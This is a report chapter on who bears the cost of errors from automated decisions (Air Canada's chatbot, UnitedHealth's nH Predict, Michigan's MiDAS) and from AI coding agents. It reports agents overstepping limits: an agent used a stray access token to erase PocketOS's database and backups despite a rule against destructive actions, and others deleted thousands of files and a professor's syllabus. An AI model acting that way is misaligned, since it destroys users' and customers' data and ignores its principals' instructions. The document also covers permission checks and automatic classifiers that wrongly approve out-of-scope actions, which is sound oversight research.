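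## Automated decisions whose errors fall on customers and claimants

A driver who trusts a car's automation too much risks their own life. When an airline's chatbot misinforms a passenger, or an insurer's software underestimates how long a patient needs nursing care, the company that chose the system loses little unless someone makes it pay. The passenger and the patient chose the company but had no say in the software, and people who claim unemployment benefits can't even choose the agency. The third-party prediction implies that organisations in this position will over-delegate a good deal.

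The three cases below show how much of the loss eventually fell on the organisation and how long that took. They became known because something went wrong, so they aren't evidence of how common such failures are.

### One wrong answer from an airline

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

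Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount on 17 November and spent months arguing with Air Canada by email. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The airline later told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

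The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Customers, he found, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024, 15 months after the first request, he ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so even this award seems to have been slightly too small.)

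Moffatt recovered almost the whole loss, but only by pursuing the claim for over a year without a lawyer. Nobody has disclosed how many other passengers received the same answer. If the chatbot misled 50 passengers, each lost the same amount, and only Moffatt claimed, the airline paid about 2.5% of their combined loss. Someone at the airline could have compared the chatbot's answer with the policy page in a few minutes, so leaving it unchecked was probably over-delegation even if few passengers asked.

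The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was. Courts and regulators have since faced similar arguments about generative AI, as in the German case over Google's search summaries. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this is one official's view and not yet law. Still, a company that launches a chatbot today has less reason than Air Canada had to expect that it can disown its answers.

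### The dispute over nH Predict

More than half of the people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, now get coverage through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often decide in advance whether to pay for care after a hospital stay, for example in a skilled nursing facility, and can stop paying while the patient is still receiving it. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of such plans, has used naviHealth for these reviews since 2019 and bought the company in 2020. naviHealth's model, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in care.

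In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the model in place of doctors to cut off care. It also alleges that managers told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. The plaintiffs put the company's savings at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their claim that some of them had to pay up to $70,000 for care themselves.

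The complaint's two best-known numbers are weaker than they look. The "90% error rate" it attributes to the model is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs believe are reversed. If 10 of 100 denied patients appeal and 9 win, only 9% of all denials have been shown to be wrong, and the 90 that weren't appealed could be right or wrong. For its claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, the complaint cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

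UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. Nurses and therapists called care coordinators use it to prepare for a patient's discharge and to decide when to review a case. They can approve care, but only physicians can deny it. The company says the physicians don't rely on the model, and that coordinators stopped using it for advance approvals in May 2023.

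No court has decided who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The same court's *Order* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the model's goals, the savings it expected and the incentives it gave its staff. The order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, it is impossible to tell from that increase how much the model contributed.

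By September 2026, the estates of two more plaintiffs had taken over their claims. The court had not certified the case as a class action, and a *Minute Entry* (2026) from that month gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses.

### What happens when few patients appeal

The best figures on appeals come from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), whose report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth, which handled half of the requests, denied 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according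 to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, none of these naviHealth decisions involved nH Predict, because the company had stopped using it for advance approvals a year earlier. The figures therefore don't measure the model's accuracy. They also weaken the plaintiffs' inference from their 90% figure, since decisions made without the model were overturned at even higher rates.

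The figures do show how few denials anyone challenges. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *w* the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial, the share of wrong denials that the insurer has to correct is:

*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

In the inspector general's figures, 18% of denials were appealed (*a* = 0.18) and 95% of those were overturned (*r* = 0.95), but nobody knows *w*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, insurers corrected 18% of their mistakes. If half were wrong, insurers corrected 29%, and if a tenth were wrong, they corrected 68%. The lower values of *w* are possible because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

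Suppose half of the unappealed denials are wrong and each stay costs $10,000 (an invented price). Out of 100 denials, about 58 are wrong, and the insurer reverses 17 of them. It pays $170,000 of the $580,000 it owed for care and keeps the other $410,000. A reversal usually costs the insurer little more than approving the request would have, because it only has to pay for care it already owed. To remove the gain from wrong denials, each reversal would have to cost the insurer about 3.4 times the price of the care.

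Delay makes appeals less useful because patients leaving hospital need a bed immediately, and those who can't pay for one may go home before an appeal succeeds. The lawsuit also alleges that UnitedHealth immediately sent new denials to patients who won an appeal, so that they had to keep appealing until they gave up. Patients normally have to complete every stage of appeal before they can sue. The judge waived this requirement because the alleged loop would have made it pointless, but UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) still lists unfinished appeals among its defences. If that defence succeeds, patients who gave up on their appeals would also lose the chance to recover their costs in court.

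Federal law can block other claims too. In July 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a separate suit that used state law to challenge how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of benefit fraud, often with no human check. The system also searched claims going back six more years. MiDAS was rule-based and did not learn from data as modern AI systems do, but it is an earlier case of errors falling on claimants, and the only one of the three cases with a measured error rate.

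Three different error rates are in circulation:

- The state auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This is the source of the often-quoted rate of 92%.
- The agency's own review of more than 20,000 cases found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that this rate applies to findings no human had reviewed.
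- A later review of all 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

The last figure is the best estimate for the whole programme because it doesn't depend on who appealed or which cases the agency reviewed first.

Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged the system had automatically added large fines and penalties to the benefits people allegedly owed. The state then took money from people's pay. One accused worker who spoke to Bridge Magazine had declared bankruptcy. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, so many missed the deadline to appeal and had no real chance to object.

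In August 2017, the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. Compensation took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, but the state fought the case until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The AI Incident Database reports that only about 8,100 of roughly 40,000 accused people qualified. According to Michigan Public (2022), the settlement excluded anyone whose money the state first took before a cut-off date in March 2015. Those who qualified received less than $2,500 each on average, before lawyers' fees.

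The refunds only returned money the state should never have taken, so the settlement was the main extra cost of the errors. Michigan's taxpayers paid it, while the agency's director moved to another government job. An official deciding in 2013 whether to pay people to check the accusations had little reason to worry about a settlement that would come a decade later, probably when someone else was in charge.

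### How much came back

| | Air Canada's chatbot | nH Predict | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known error rate | Unknown | Unknown; the alleged 90% covers only appealed denials | 85% of all accusations, 93% of those without human review |
| Saving to the organisation | Not disclosed | Hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the plaintiffs | Unknown; the state had to refund $20.8 million |
| Loss to the person affected | About $650 (Canadian) | Up to $70,000, and in some cases worse health or death, according to the plaintiffs | Benefits, fines and seized pay |
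| Share that came back | Nearly all of Moffatt's loss; nothing known for other passengers | Nothing from the lawsuit so far | Refunds, plus compensation for about a fifth of the accused |
| Delay | 15 months | Nearly three years from the first complaint to the latest filings, with no verdict | Two years after the programme ended for refunds, over eight for compensation |

Moffatt's case has the shortest delay and the most complete recovery, but also the smallest loss. Moffatt could easily prove the airline's error with a screenshot, and the tribunal was cheap and simple enough to use without a lawyer. Someone accused by MiDAS had to show that a government database was wrong about work they had done years before, and might not have learned of the accusation until the state took part of their wages.

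### Saving money, not knowing, or trusting the system

An organisation that bears little of the cost of its errors has little reason to prevent them, but this doesn't explain why it automated the work in the first place. Saving money is an obvious motive, and Michigan was certainly under financial pressure. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3% during the recession and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010. Financial pressure doesn't fully explain whom the agency pursued, however, because a state audit found that it was doing too little to collect unpaid taxes from employers (Michigan Public, *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud*, 2017). Employers may have been harder to pursue because they could afford lawyers, which would fit the cost explanation, but the audit doesn't establish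 this.

UnitedHealth's denial rates are high even where the company says it doesn't use the nH Predict model. MedCity News (2026) reports that in June 2024 UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 71% for long-term care hospitals. Insurers outside the three largest denied 41% and 42%, respectively. So if UnitedHealth denies too much care, its wish to save money may be a larger cause than its software, and removing the model might change little.

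But financial incentives don't fully determine denial rates. All 19 insurers in the inspector general's study save money when they deny a nursing stay, yet their denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences among their patients probably don't explain the whole range. A high denial rate also doesn't prove a profit motive, since KFF found that traditional Medicare, which the government runs, denied 22.9% of the much smaller number of requests it reviewed.

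Ignorance of the error rate fits the Air Canada case best. Nothing suggests that the airline knew about the wrong answer before Moffatt complained, and an employee then promised to look into correcting it. Ignorance doesn't explain the airline's refusal to pay, because by then it knew. In Michigan, officials may not have known at first that most accusations were false, but they had the means to find out. Nearly all the findings that people appealed were overturned, and reviewing a few dozen files would have revealed the problem. The agency's poor notices also reduced the number of appeals, which might have warned its managers. The agency's low cost share may therefore have helped keep its managers ignorant.

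Managers in these cases may also have believed software would be more accurate or treat people more equally than overworked staff, but there is little public evidence of what they believed. The documents UnitedHealth must hand over could provide some. If a study had found nH Predict's estimates accurate before the company adopted it, that would support this explanation. A forecast of savings with no test of accuracy would instead support the cost explanation.

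### Where organisations limited the software

Michigan's agency moved away from full automation, and naviHealth says it stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals. Customers and claimants would have borne most of the errors in both cases, so a purely selfish organisation had little reason to stop unless its own share of the cost was rising. That may have happened here. Michigan acted only after its errors had harmed tens of thousands of people and led to lawsuits and audits. The complaint against naviHealth cites an investigation of the model by the health news site STAT, and the company made its change two months after STAT published it. naviHealth doesn't give a reason for the change.

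In June 2025, all the major Medicare Advantage insurers pledged to make advance approval easier for patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*. The pledge is weak evidence that insurers are showing restraint about automation, because it emphasises using more technology to speed up the process.

UnitedHealth's account of its own procedure is a better test of the third-party prediction. The insurer pays when a reviewer wrongly approves a stay, and the patient pays when a reviewer wrongly denies one. A company that cared only about its own losses would check approvals carefully and let software handle denials. UnitedHealth says it does the reverse, letting a single coordinator approve care but requiring a physician for every denial. That would count against the prediction, although the promise in its insurance contracts may leave it little choice.

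The procedure protects patients only if the physicians examine each case. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians. The plaintiffs allege that the coordinators feel bound to follow the model's predicted dates. If so, the model could still determine which patients the physicians consider for denial. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated and paid its coordinators, which should show whether they were free to disagree with the model.

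## AI agents with access to the delegator's own data and money

A person who lets an AI agent work on their own computer usually bears the loss if it deletes the wrong files or buys the wrong product. Under the restraint prediction, these people would delegate less or check the agent closely whenever that loss could be large. Coding agents provide the best evidence so far, because many ask for permission before they act, and the companies that run them can count how often users agree.

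### How much users let an agent do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which then asked users to approve every action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

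Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it only around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds later.

The rest of the data comes from software that Anthropic's customers build on its models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in very simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

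The 0.8% figure is weak evidence of restraint in what people are willing to risk. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where much of the work is reading, editing and testing files, so even a reckless user would seldom need an irreversible action. Whether a deletion is reversible also depends on backups, which may not have been visible to the classifier.

### Earned trust or over-delegation

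Less checking is appropriate if the agent has become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, by watching its work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

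Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, as we would expect if reluctance limits how much people delegate. The comparison behind this conclusion is loose, as Anthropic acknowledges. In tests, its model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The first figure measures task difficulty and the second measures how long the software runs, so the gap between them doesn't measure people's reluctance.

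A user's own experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one agent destroys $5,000 worth of work in one session out of 250, and another does so in one out of 2,000. The expected loss is $20 per session with the worse agent and $2.50 with the better one. If reading the approval requests took $10 of the user's time per session and caught every such error, it would be worth doing only with the worse agent. After 50 sessions, however, about 82% of the worse agent's users and 98% of the better agent's users would have lost nothing. Most people in both groups would have the same spotless record and might reasonably start approving everything, although this would be over-delegation for those using the worse agent.

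The usage data can't separate the two, because they show how often people approve actions automatically but not how much those people stood to lose. Automatic approval may also rise with experience partly because of who keeps using the agent. Someone who loses a week's work in the tenth session may stop using the agent before the 750th, and people who trusted it from the beginning may use it more.

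### Three deletions

In April 2026, PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent erased the company's database in nine seconds, despite a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the agent had come across an access token for the company's infrastructure while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It reportedly deleted the backups too. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

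The second case is less certain because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer wrote in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to the article, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. A Windows directory junction, a folder that points to another folder, apparently made the original files look like part of the copy.

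In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. The Saudi newspaper Al Watan reports in *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) that he afterwards found a message in which Claude admitted deleting the final syllabus for the autumn 2026 term and the constitutional law notes from 2023. Baude restored everything through Dropbox and published the story as a warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

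| | PocketOS | Developer's project | Baude's teaching files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a problem in a test system | Change a test copy | Update page numbers |
| Access that did the damage | A token that reached the live database | A link from the copy to the originals | Permission to change files beyond the old notes |
| Backups | Reportedly deleted with the data | Local version history, also lost | Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach |
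| Outcome | 30-hour outage, data recovered after two days | 48,218 files deleted, no recovery reported | Everything restored |
| Who paid | PocketOS and its customers | The developer | Baude, in time and worry |

All three delegators asked for something minor. Updating page numbers is a low-stakes task if the worst outcome is a wrong number, but the agent could also delete the current syllabus, so the stakes were much higher. A delegator who judges the risk by the task, and not by everything the agent can reach, will underestimate the possible loss. The low-stakes prediction therefore fits these cases better than the third-party prediction.

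PocketOS and the developer had also told the agent not to do what it did. An instruction takes seconds to write, whereas setting up an account that can't touch the original files may take an hour. The model of AI advice described earlier predicts that people will be tempted to skip the protection that takes more work. Since instructions don't reliably stop an agent, giving it access it doesn't need is over-delegation, even if the delegator never meant it to use that access.

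Baude was out of the room, but watching the agent would probably not have saved the files, because nobody can read and stop an unexpected deletion that takes nine seconds. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they interrupted agents that had misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they did so because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users may therefore reflect good supervision of the work but still offer little protection against sudden losses.

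PocketOS's customers, car rental firms that had not chosen to use the agent, temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records. But PocketOS also had a strong reason to protect its database, because a software company that loses its whole database could lose its business. The case therefore counts against the restraint prediction at least as much as it supports the third-party one.

### Counting the failures

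A few well-publicised cases can't show how often such losses happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes a collection of 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for supervising agents, so it benefits if companies worry about such failures.

The total doesn't show who bears the cost. Cyera's collection covers business systems, where a single failure often hurts both the company and its customers, as it did at PocketOS. To use the cases as evidence, researchers would have to record for each one who chose to use the agent, who lost what, and who compensated whom. They would also need to know how the cases became public, because a company can hide the loss of its own files more easily than an outage that locks out its customers.

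In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and the sample is only a fraction of one company's traffic. Most of those actions were probably intended and harmless, so 188 known failures are compatible with a very low failure rate.

### Why approval requests stop working

Someone who reads every permission request carefully at first may soon approve them out of habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do object when there is something substantial to judge.

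The 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

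The testers weren't risking their own files, so the low overall rate is weak evidence about people who are. The decline during a session is more informative, because what the testers stood to lose didn't change and so can't explain why they became less careful. People working on their own data could develop the same habit, since they also see mostly harmless requests.

People's reports about their real work are consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners. A third of those asked about permissions (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. About a fifth approved requests by default. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as accessing the internet or reading sensitive files, without close review. Developers who carefully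 reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%) as other developers (67%).

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Less cautious people may still come across more incidents for other reasons, so hearing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless. But stories like Baude's may restrain people less than their writers hope.

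Approving the requests without reading them can be sensible. In the earlier example, the worse agent caused an expected loss of $20 per session, and reading the requests took $10 of the user's time. If the user caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, reading would prevent $2.72 of loss. A user who bears the whole loss would be right to skip the reading and look for better protection. It would be over-delegation if the user failed to use a safeguard that costs less than it saves, such as a backup or a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't reach anything important.

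### Automatic checks and default settings

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. At that rate, it would prevent $17.80 of the $20 loss in the example, with almost no effort from the user.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These people were working on real projects, so the manual figure suggests that having something to lose doesn't make human approval reliable. But users chose which mode to work in, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference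 may not be entirely due to the mode.

Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in these results, and other evidence is less favourable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checks in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the user's original request. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because an action can go beyond the request without looking dangerous. For example, an agent might delete what seems to be a leftover copy, and the September case suggests how much harm that could do.

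In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many users now have to change a setting to make Claude Code ask before acting, which it did by default before August. If people mostly keep the default, the willingness brake depends partly on the vendor's choice, and the vendor doesn't bear most of the loss when a customer's files disappear.

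Many users had switched off permission checks themselves before the change, and as of June a quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off. This is the strongest evidence in the usage data against the restraint prediction, but the figure doesn't separate out sessions that ran in a sandbox, where switching off the checks may be harmless.

### Backups that people count on

A reliable backup greatly reduces the loss from an agent's error. If restoring the files takes $200 worth of time, an error that would otherwise cost $5,000 costs $200, and the worse agent's expected loss falls from $20 to 80 cents per session. A delegator with such a backup can let the agent run unchecked without over-delegating. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on backups and the version-control system Git for this reason.

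A backup doesn't protect the delegator if the agent can delete it along with the files. The developer in the September case reportedly lost the project's local Git history, and PocketOS reportedly lost its backups. A delegator may judge the agent's reliability correctly and still delegate too much because they are wrong about the backup. Telling them how often agents fail would not correct that mistake. Trying to restore a file would show whether the backup works and, if it is stored separately, that the agent can't reach it.

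People can lose data to an AI agent even when they are thinking about the risk of deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who lost files during a test of protections against deletion.

### Agents that buy and trade

People have delegated much less spending than coding so far. In Anthropic's sample, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent of actions. Claude rated one group of actions, cryptocurrency trades made for profit, 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. If people were trusting these agents with their own savings, this would be good evidence against the restraint prediction. But Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and the ratings don't show how much money was involved or whose it was.

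The low share of financial actions could reflect the willingness brake, since people may be reluctant to give agents access to their money. It could also be low because software is easier to test than an investment decision, or because shops and banks may not yet accept agents. The sample also counts individual actions, so one coding task with 200 steps counts as much as 100 purchases that take two steps each.

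Spending limits let people delegate purchases without risking much. Suppose an agent buys the wrong item one time in fifty and the item can't be returned. With a limit of $40 per purchase, the expected loss on each purchase is at most 80 cents, so approving each one may not be worth the trouble. If the agent can spend from a $5,000 account with no limit, the expected loss could be as high as $100. A user who sets the $40 limit and then approves everything automatically has already shown restraint, but would look careless to someone who saw only the record of approvals.

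However, people don't always use such rules to block anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, which included booking an airport ride. The experiment compared approving each action, letting a model handle some approvals, and setting four rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues, the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. When setting rules, people mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task. As in Anthropic's experiment, the participants weren't risking their own money.

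It is often unclear who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky". US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a user who gave an agent the card may have authorised whatever it buys. For debit cards and bank transfers, US rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it. Those rules were written for people, and it isn't obvious how they apply to software.

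While the rules are unsettled, many users may assume they can get a refund. If those users let an agent buy carelessly, their behaviour would fit the cost explanation and not count against the restraint prediction.

### Where people hold back

People set firm limits on some kinds of access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative control of their computer, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. By contrast, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. These people give the agent more freedom where a mistake would harm them less, as the restraint prediction implies.

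Wu and colleagues found similar precautions. Of their respondents, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted the agent's access, and half had another person review high-risk changes. They also cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would accept less AI autonomy in tasks where they were responsible for the outcome.

These are all people's own accounts of what they do or would do, and the same surveys contain signs that they are less careful in practice. Requiring approval before a risky action achieves little if the developer approves it without looking. In Wu and colleagues' data, developers who gave agents more autonomy did not add more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. Autonomy also varied much more between developers than between activities, such as testing and security work. If stakes were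 the main influence, we might expect the activity to matter more, although one developer's security work can put far more at risk than another's.

Only a few of the answers compare the developer's own loss with someone else's. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. An employer usually owns the data at work, so the third-party prediction implies the opposite. However, a hobby project may be worth little, while a developer could lose their job over a serious mistake at work.

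In Wu and colleagues' survey, however, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure people, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. This fits the prediction that people over-delegate more when errors would harm third parties, but such projects may also have more tests and reviews later on that would catch errors before anyone was hurt.

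A fairer comparison would follow the same developers on two projects of similar value, one their own and one belonging to a client, with the same agent and the same backups. Companies that run coding agents already record which actions people approve and how quickly. If developers approved risky commands faster on the client's project, that would directly support the third-party prediction. If there were no difference in speed, habit would be a better explanation than who bears the loss.
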